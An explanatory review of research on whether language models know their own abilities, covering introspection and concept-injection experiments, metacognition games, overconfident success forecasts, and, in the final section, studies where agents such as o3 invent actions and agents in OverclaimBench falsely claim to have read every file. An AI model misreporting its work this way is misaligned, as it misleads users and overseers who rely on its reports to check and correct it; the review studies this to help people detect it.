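The 2025 research in which Anthropic found that Claude misdescribed its own addition also helps to explain why a model claims to know some things and not others. Claude declines to answer by default, but internal features that respond to familiar people and things can suppress that default. Claude therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated these features, Claude began to claim that Batkin plays chess.

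The mechanism can also fail on its own. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, familiarity may suppress the "I don't know" response, and the model may invent an answer. This experiment did not test claims of ability, but if they work in a similar way, a controller that had read hundreds of papers on wireless power might answer yes to a question about range because the subject is familiar.

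Even for a simple fact, a model's knowledge and its claims can come from different mechanisms. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* describes an Anthropic finding that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

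### Does a model know itself better than others do?

None of this rules out introspection, meaning a model's report about an internal state that is caused by that state and not inferred from general knowledge. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, rejected one possible example, a model's description of how it had gone about a piece of "creative" writing. But they accepted a case in which a model worked out its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software chooses among likely next words. They considered this a minimal form of introspection because the setting influenced the report.

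Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider that definition too weak. A model might infer from its erratic text that its temperature is high, but anyone else reading the text could do the same. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their temperature experiments, models could appear to meet the weaker definition while failing this one. Their standard suits the engineer, who gains nothing from the controller's self-report if another program could produce an equally reliable assessment from the same records with no more computation.

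In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained a model to predict features of its answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of an answer or the ethical position it would take. They then trained a different model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions, and it was less accurate than the first model. They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour through additional training, without retraining it to predict its new answers. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, which is good evidence that they used something other than memorised facts about GPT-4o. But the method failed on more complex tasks, and planning a tenfold increase in range is far more complex than predicting one character.

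Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) looked for a similar advantage in 21 open models' knowledge of language. In this area, researchers can measure the probability a model gives to a sentence and compare it with the model's answers to questions about that sentence. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no evidence of this. The two studies don't contradict each other, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and tested different abilities. But they do suggest that self-access doesn't come automatically with a skill, so a model can be good at grammar and still be no better than a similar model at reporting what it knows about grammar.

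### Planting a thought and asking about it

When researchers compare models, they can still disagree about what the outside model could have known. In late 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a more direct method called concept injection, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). As a language model processes text, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers can find the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. They then know something about the model's internal state that appears nowhere in the conversation, and can ask whether the model notices it.

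In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later investigation, for example, the researcher tells the model in the prompt that she can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. The others are controls. In each trial she asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The researchers score detection separately from naming the concept.

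Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes passed both parts. In the capital letters example, it reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from noticing that it was writing about shouting. But even with the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials, and other models did so less often. It raised few false alarms, so a "yes" was strong evidence of an injection. But it usually answered "no" even when a thought had been injected, so that answer was very little evidence against one.

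A model's report that it detected something can be more reliable than its description of what it detected. Claude described the injected concept as overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that these descriptions may be embellishments, probably encouraged by the prompt, with no basis in the model's internal state. Someone who confirmed that the power controller had correctly detected a change in its own processing should still not believe its account of what the change was like.

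A model can also deny an injection when its internal activations show signs that it detected one. *Latent Introspection* reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied injections in its written answers. The logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would favour if the model stopped there, revealed clear signs of detection that faded in the last stages before output. When the model was given accurate information about how introspection in AI could work, it detected 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. How well a model appears to detect its own states can therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

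Training can also teach a model to answer "yes" with little basis. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), one trained variant detected 20.6% of injections but also reported an injection in 34.9% of the trials that had none. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would think the training had worked.

The largest reassessment so far is Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), also published on the blog of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI. Shiller repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. He calls the current evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally undermines the case for it.

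One such explanation is that an injection disturbs the model enough to make "yes" more likely whatever the question. To test this, researchers can ask unrelated questions whose right answer is no. In the Qwen experiments, injection shifted answers to these questions less than it shifted answers about injected thoughts, which counts against this explanation for that model. Work on other large open models has found that they can detect an anomaly without being able to say what it is about. An attempt to repeat Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B found no case that met his strict standard.

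Shiller also examined a bias in the other direction. Developers often train models to deny that they have mental states, and a model with that persona may answer no to any question about its "thoughts", whatever it has detected. This would make a model with access to its states look as if it had none. The experiments therefore measure both access and willingness to report, and researchers can't tell from a low score alone which one is lacking.

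Outsiders can't settle whether the most promising models introspect, because concept injection requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as Anthropic do not give to the public. Shiller argues that researchers inside those companies now have to show that their models differ from the open ones. That seems fair, although weak results from open models don't show that Opus 4.1's successes were illusory. Its immediate detections are still the best evidence for some introspection, but detecting a single planted concept falls far short of assessing its own capabilities.

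### Choices instead of words

Researchers can also get around trained denials by studying what models do instead of asking about their minds. Psychologists who study animals can't ask a monkey how sure it is, so they let it decline difficult trials and check whether it declines the ones it would probably get wrong. Christopher Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, turned this method into two games and tested 17 language models on questions of scientific reasoning and fact.

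In the Delegate Game, a model works with a simulated teammate. Both first answer 50 questions separately, and the model learns which ones the teammate got right. For each new question, the model either answers or hands it to the teammate, to get as many right as possible for the team. Ackerman had already recorded how each model did on these questions on its own, so he could check whether it handed over the ones it would have got wrong.

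The main difficulty is that some questions look hard to anyone, so a model can delegate them without assessing its own ability. For example, it might delegate every question full of obscure chemical names. Ackerman controlled statistically for such surface clues and still found a relation between what a model delegated and how uncertain it had been when answering alone. The strongest correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5, and even 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the choices that remains after the controls. The models also relied heavily on the surface clues, and their ability to assess themselves varied between sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

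A model can score poorly and still have a useful internal signal. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on experiments of this kind, attributes some of the differences between models to each model's threshold for acting on its confidence. Ackerman found that training had apparently left some models reluctant to delegate. Such a model might be good at predicting which questions it will fail, but answer them anyway. The power controller could likewise have an internal signal of trouble at 20 metres and still say "I can", because its training had rewarded it for attempting things.

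The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The researcher tells the model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. A model that did this perfectly would change its answer every time. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman also ran the same questions with the neutral message "Your response was lost".

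A model could also change its answer without modelling itself, by choosing at random or picking something implausible. Ackerman checked for signs of these strategies, such as new answers that tended to be the model's original second choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed self-modelling on both sets of questions once these strategies were accounted for. All three come from OpenAI, and Ackerman thinks the later stages of training play a key role. The pattern of results differed from that in the Delegate Game, so judging whether it will be right seems to be a separate skill for a model from predicting what it will say.

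Ackerman concludes that the models have limited but real metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states. The Delegate Game is the stronger evidence for this, though he acknowledges that he could not remove every surface clue or rule out that developers had trained some of this knowledge into the models. An engineer could use the game's design without deciding whether the models have metacognition. She could let the controller set up a link itself or pass the job to a standard program, and count how often the controller keeps the jobs it can do.

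### What introspection would add to a forecast

If the controller could introspect perfectly, it could report whether its "I can" came from a calculation for the installed coils or from a product brochure in its training data. It could also report how uncertain it had been at each step and whether it had assumed a value for the coils' quality factor. The engineer could use these reports to see where to look for a mistake.

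They would not tell her the quality factor. When Kurs and colleagues overestimated theirs, the cause they gave was a layer of oxide on the copper, and no amount of attention to their own reasoning would have revealed it. A physical forecast depends on the model's reasoning and on the equipment. If success requires both, the chance of success is:

P(link works) = P(calculation is right) × P(equipment is as assumed, given that the calculation is right)

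If the controller accurately puts the chance that its calculation is correct at 95%, but there is only a 30% chance that the coils are as good as the calculation assumes, the link has a 28.5% chance of working. Even complete certainty about the calculation would raise that only to 30%. If the engineer measures the coils and finds they are as good as assumed, the chance rises to 95%.

Introspection would help more with tasks whose outcome depends almost entirely on the model, such as answering an exam question from memory. Even then, an internal feeling of confidence is useful only if it tends to be higher when the model succeeds. For the power link, the most helpful output from an introspective controller might be "I have assumed a quality factor of 1,000,000 and have never measured it", because the engineer could then measure the coils.

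## How well models predict their own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested two ways for language models to predict which questions they will answer correctly. In the first, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In the second, the researchers trained the model to estimate the probability that it knew the answer before proposing one. Both methods worked fairly well, and the trained estimate rose, as it should, when the researchers supplied a relevant document or a hint. But the trained estimates were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. Later researchers have often simply asked ordinary assistants for a percentage, and have moved from exam questions to tasks that take many steps.

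### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues tested a simple case, asking models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks that each allowed one attempt at one short function. They warned each model that predicting success and then failing would have very serious consequences, but every model was still overconfident. Most models did give higher confidence to the tasks they could solve, so their forecasts separated successes from failures better than chance.

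More capable models did not reliably predict their own success better. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest to the strongest, and discrimination, the ability to tell tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, appeared to improve. The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several GPT and Llama models, so the Claude models were partly catching up.

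### A game with nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, earning $1 if the code passed every test and losing $1 if it didn't. It then saw the result and its total profit. All of this stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from its failures.

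The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. The researchers adjusted these lists for two models released later. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts overall were within a model's ability. A model that accepted everything would break even on average. One that perfectly predicted its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered, or $4.50 over nine.

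GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of those offered, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially. But every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, although the models had failed half the time.

To find out why the models chose badly, Barkan and colleagues compared each decision with the forecast that came with it. They found that each model accepted nearly every contract above some level of confidence and declined nearly every one below it. The models were therefore acting sensibly on their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. For a contract with probability of success p, the expected profit is:

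p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

If a contract earns a model $1 for success and loses it $1 for failure, it is worth taking when the chance of success is above 50%. Suppose a model states 80% for every task it can do and 65% for every task it can't. Those forecasts imply average earnings of 60 cents and 30 cents per contract, so the model should accept everything. If it can't do half the tasks, it breaks even. If it can't do 70% of them, it loses an average of 40 cents per contract. Subtracting 20 points from each forecast gives 60% and 45%. The tasks are still ranked the same way, but the model now declines the ones it can't do and never loses money.

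The successful models improved in much the same way. Their discrimination hardly changed, and most of their extra profit came from declining more contracts.

A small fall in confidence had a large effect because the models were cautious with money. Barkan and colleagues worked out how cautious from the confidence at which each model switched from declining to accepting. At that threshold, p, the two choices must be equally good:

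p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the model's profit so far, and u(w) is the value it places on that profit, inferred from its choices. Suppose a model that has earned nothing accepts only contracts where it puts its chance of success above 75%. If we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then u(−1) must be −3, so the model gives losing a dollar three times as much weight as gaining one. Every model was risk-averse in this sense. When the threshold is that high, a modest drop in confidence can push many contracts below it.

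The game is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Every model had solved the solvable tasks and failed the others, so a model could do well just by knowing what language models generally find hard. An engineer who had seen other models' results could have made the same predictions.

### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected models to predict their own success better once they had started a task. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a bug in an existing software project. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call and a final one after the agent had submitted its fix.

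All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, because they quickly became confident on the ones they would solve. They later became worse at this than they had been at the start, because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their estimates after submission than in their estimates after the first tool call. Models that could reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

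Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied the same question on 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro, which change 107 lines of code on average. They asked a second agent built on the same model for the estimates, not the agent doing the repair. An agent asked before the work could read the project but not run or change anything, while a reviewing agent asked afterwards saw the finished repair. In a further version, they told the reviewing agent to look for problems before giving its estimate.

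| Model | Actual success | Overconfidence before / after / after bug search (points) | AUROC before / after / after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 / 39 / 26 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 / 55 / 40 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 / 34 / 20 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

When Gemini reviewed finished work, it predicted a 77% chance of success on average, but the true success rate was 22%. Before starting the work, it predicted 99% on average, so its forecasts could hardly differ from one task to another.

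Seeing the finished repair helped the models surprisingly little in judging whether it had succeeded. For all three, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. GPT's 0.62, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Barkan and colleagues also found that some models' discrimination improved by the end, so these results don't establish that reviews are generally worse than forecasts.

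Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, that the agent would need to know the exact name of an option in another program. The repair failed, although the reviewer had seen code that seemed sound and given it an 82% chance.

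The researchers also asked for estimates at three points during the work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The Sonnet models, by contrast, had become more confident as they worked. The two studies differ in their models, the difficulty of the tasks and whether the worker or an observer gave the estimate, so it is hard to say why the trends differed. In both studies, the change in confidence helped little in identifying failures. Claude's confidence even fell slightly further on the tasks it would solve (46 points) than on those it would fail (38 points), so an operator who stopped jobs when confidence dropped would have discarded work that was going to succeed.

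A model may also be able to recognise a hard task without recognising a bad attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this with small Qwen agents in a text-based world of household tasks. The untrained agents' confidence had AUROC scores of 0.74 to 0.88 for comparisons between different tasks, but only about 0.65 for comparisons between attempts at the same task. Just counting the steps an attempt had taken did better, at 0.68 to 0.75.

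Getting a second opinion from another company's model doesn't solve the problem either. Before starting work, the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed on whether a repair would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models agreed mostly because all three were too optimistic.

### Asking for faults

Reviewers told to look for bugs were better calibrated than either the forecasts or the ordinary reviews. In one case, an agent tried and failed to make a library website use an additional book identifier. The change looked small and sensible, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data further, found that another part of the program would still leave out the identifier, and gave the change a 25% chance.

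That reviewer had found a real fault, but asking a model to look for bugs could also simply lower its estimates for every repair. To check, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad repairs. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for good repairs and 12 for bad ones, so the search made them lower without helping to distinguish the two. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. These gaps suggest that the search helped those two models identify bad repairs, although neither gap is statistically significant. The search also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

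Even the improved estimates scored worse than answering 50% every time, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. GPT scored 0.31, Gemini 0.51 and Claude 0.26.

### People and chatbots after the same test

People are overconfident too, so Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and four chatbots the same tasks. These included answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and Academy Award winners, and playing a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both groups overestimated how well they would do and had similar success rates.

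People and chatbots differed afterwards, when the researchers asked how many answers they had got right. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 correct answers and get 15. They typically then estimate about 16, so they learn something from taking the test. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

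That was an extreme case. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches on average, about as many as the people did, and Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots. Barkan and colleagues note that the models in this study were about as good as people, or better, at telling which of their answers were right. They were weak at revising an overall estimate after the attempt.

Debates are a useful test of how well models predict their own success, because each side gets new evidence against itself as the debate goes on. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates between ten models. Each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. Only one side can win, so the estimates should average about 50%. Instead, the average started at 73% and rose to 83%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at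 75% or more.

Some debates paired unequal models, so a strong model could reasonably have been confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen therefore also had models debate identical copies of themselves, where their average confidence should have been 50%. Instead, it rose from 64% to 75% during the debates. When the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50% but still rose to 57%.

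The timing may explain some of the increase, because each model gave its estimate just after its own speech, before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. But a well-calibrated debater would allow for a reply it hadn't read yet. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, at 65% on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models'.

### When confident mistakes cost points

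Most exams penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank, so it makes sense to guess. RadLE 2.0, a medical-image diagnosis test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, removes this incentive. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A correct diagnosis at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

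The test has 200 cases worth up to ten points each, for a maximum of 2,000. A reader who answered every case with full confidence and got half right would score zero. If they instead said "I don't know" to the half they would get wrong, they would score 1,000. The panel of radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists', but it did not rank first on this score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a person. The researchers say several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often. The problem was worst among openly available models and models trained specifically for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

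The models had quickly become better at diagnosis, but they had not improved as quickly at flagging cases they couldn't diagnose. In the first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of 50 cases, trainees 45% and GPT-5, then the best model, 30%. The version 2.0 rankings are provisional because the CRASH Lab has announced the full paper but not yet published it.

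### Do current models do better?

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues used models released around the end of 2025. The chatbot and debate studies used even older models. RadLE 2.0 is the exception, with several models from 2026.

Newer models do better on single questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) lists Brier scores of 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6. The one human tester scored 0.105. This continues the trend that Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude models, although part of the improvement may come from better answers rather than better judgement about them.

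Other current models still state nearly the same confidence in every answer. On one set of research questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 123 answers. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) is the closest follow-up to Barkan and colleagues on forecasts made before a task. It tested three openly available models on jobs that an agent does by typing commands, such as configuring a server. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and the two small models by 22 and 38. On the harder set, all three lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell by more.

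Models with very different abilities can make the same forecast. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did. Both models may have been judging how hard the task looked, which happened to give GLM-5.2 a nearly accurate forecast.

The small models were also worse at recognising success afterwards. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. This limits the benefit of letting a small model try many times, because it often can't pick out the attempt that worked.

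In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its forecasts averaged 62%, but it resolved only about 10% of the conjectures. It tended to give higher probabilities to the ones it resolved. The researchers did not set a fixed budget for each problem, so the results don't show how many it could have resolved with more effort.

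The way the model chose the problems probably made its record look worse. Suppose a forecaster's errors are random and average zero over all open problems. If it picks the problems with the highest forecasts, it will pick many whose forecasts are too high, so it will look overconfident on that list. This is also a reason to be wary of the power link controller's claim about 20 metres, because the controller chose to make that claim and it isn't a random sample of everything the controller might have said.

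Low calibration error on hard problems can be misleading. On 398 problems in theoretical computer science, Claude Opus 4.8's error was only about 2%, compared with 4% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a checking program accepted only about 2% of Opus 4.8's proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) points out that a model can get a low error by giving every proof a very low probability, without being able to tell which ones are right. The program accepted 12% to 18% of Sol's proofs, so Sol was much more useful despite its larger calibration error.

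*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch and then rate their own work. In these preliminary experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated their work about 20 points too high on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for some programs that actually scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually rated its work too low, typically by more than 10 points.

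This may not show that Opus 5 is more modest, because its average score was 97%, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. On one of the hardest programs, Opus 5 and Sol each predicted a score of about 70%, but Opus 5 scored 7% and Sol scored 14.5%.

### Modest in general, overconfident about the task

These results can be compatible with Variengien's finding that recent models underestimate their general level. Similarly, a chess player who doesn't know how much she has improved may guess too low a rating and still expect to win a game she will lose.

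A model's low estimate of its general level and its forecast for a particular task may also have different sources. The estimate may come from descriptions of older systems, as Variengien suggests, while the forecast can depend more on whether the task looks familiar and whether a solution seems easy to imagine. Either may therefore differ from the model's real success rate.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found a similar contrast within GPT-5.5, which overestimated the quality of its work but greatly underestimated its speed. On the program-rebuilding tasks, it overrated its results by about 20 points, and it expected to take 72 minutes on average but took 17.5. Its time estimates were much the same for every task, roughly an hour and a half, as if they reflected how long such jobs usually take rather than the particular task.

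Forecasts of success may likewise vary less than actual success rates. Across these studies, overconfidence was greatest where success was rare, as with the conjectures and Gemini's repairs. It was smaller for GLM-5.2, which solved 73% of the easier tasks, and Opus 5, which scored nearly full marks, was underconfident. The models and tasks differ too much for this to prove anything, but it is the pattern we would expect from flat forecasts. A model that forecast 70% every time would be overconfident by 50 points on tasks it solves 20% of the time and underconfident by 25 points on tasks it solves 95% of the time.

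If the controller's forecasts are flat in this way, the engineer can't correct them by subtracting the same amount from each one. Subtracting enough to correct the forecast at 20 metres would make her reject jobs at 2 metres that the controller does reliably.

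## How truthfully agents report the work they have done

A report of finished work is easier to check than a forecast. If the controller gives itself a 70% chance of powering a receiver 20 metres away and then fails, it may just have been unlucky, and the engineer would need many more attempts to find out whether the forecast was wrong. But if the controller claims twenty power readings and the scaffold logged twelve, the report is false. A false report matters even if the link works, because the engineer will judge what the controller can do next partly by what it says it has done.

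An error in such a report is also less excusable than a wrong forecast. The controller can check how many readings it took by looking at its own tool results, which normally stay in its context (the text a model can draw on as it writes), whereas forecasting its success at 20 metres requires it to predict the behaviour of coils it may never have measured.

### The laptop that o3 did not have

In 2025, the research organisation Transluce examined a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that it frequently made up actions. In one conversation, o3 said it had timed some code by running it outside ChatGPT, on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, and copying the numbers across. It also gave the versions of the operating system and Python on this machine, which did not exist. In another conversation, about generating a random prime number, o3 invented the steps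 it had taken and then made excuses for its mistakes. Transluce found similar behaviour in the related models o1 and o3-mini.

The details about the laptop make the story sound more credible, but they are not evidence for it, because o3 could have named any laptop without the risk of being proved wrong. A list of twenty power readings does carry that risk, since someone else could check them with a meter.

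OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it later rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues gave long but feasible file reviews to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change. The models left files unopened in 219 of 300 runs and misled the user about it in 205 of those. The change clearly didn't solve the problem, but the study can't show whether it helped because it didn't test o3.

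### What happened in 1,140 file reviews

Those runs were part of OverclaimBench, a test with five scenarios in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Depending on the scenario, the agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), checks the configuration of a company's servers (100), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vets mathematical proofs (240), or plans a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519). Every collection fits within the context of every commercial model in the test, so those agents couldn't have skipped files for lack of room. The prompts also asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, which gave them an obvious place to mention any gaps.

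Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), even though one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs (52.8%), did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%) and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, which together make up 80.4% of the 774 runs.

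Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them.

The omissions were often subtler. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't require reading it, and 85 of the files had never entered the agent's context. An honest report would have been easy to write. In another run, Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its review.

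The table gives the results for each model. The three columns on the right cover only runs in which the agent left files unopened. They don't always add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
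| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok made explicit false claims far less often than any other model, but it usually didn't mention the gaps in its reviews, so its users learned of them no more often than Fable 5's did. Opus 5 admitted its gaps most often, but 59% of its incomplete reviews were still misleading. Fable 5 was the most likely to open every file, but when it didn't, it claimed a full review about three-quarters of the time.

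We can estimate how much to trust an agent's claim that it read everything. The study's categories don't show how many of the 366 agents that opened every file also made this claim, but suppose they all did. The claim would then be true in 366 reviews and false in 409, so a reader who saw it should put the chance that the agent opened every file at 47%, compared with 32% before seeing it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, not much higher than the 1.5 assumed for the controller's "I can". This is the best case, since some agents that opened every file probably never said so.

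Agents also read much less than they opened. They received every distinctive line of the collection in only 19.3% of runs. Even among runs where the agent opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of a collection claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so losing track of a few missed files doesn't explain all of the overclaiming.

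### The defects that readers never heard about

A false claim to have read everything would do little harm if the unread files contained nothing important, so Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection. One was a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off, and another was a backup job that had been failing for weeks while reporting success. The researchers first checked that a model shown only the relevant files would report each defect, and that it would report nothing once they had repaired the defect.

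Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while those that opened every file missed 32.4%. Most of the difference comes from what the agents read, not from the false claim itself. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The false claim does harm later because it gives the user a reason not to look again.

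Agents that admitted their gaps missed 76.8% of the defects, more than any other group. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find even for agents that read the files. A score based only on defects found would rank these reviews last, but the agents at least told the user that more work remained.

The transcript is less helpful when an agent reads a file and then misdescribes its contents. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly, approved the proof without mentioning the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The transcript couldn't disprove that claim because it showed only that the proof had entered the model's context, not how carefully the model had checked it. Similarly, if the controller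 wrote "I checked the coil data", its log could show that it had opened the data file, but someone would have to ask it about the contents to find out whether it had noticed an error.

### Handing the work to other agents

A large review is easier to finish if several agents share it, so Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models. In half of the runs, they required the main agent to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents, helpers that each have their own context. In the other half, they prohibited delegation.

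Delegating to subagents improved the reviews. The share of lines that agents read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects they reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. With subagents, Fable 5 left files unopened in 22 runs and did not disclose this in any of them.

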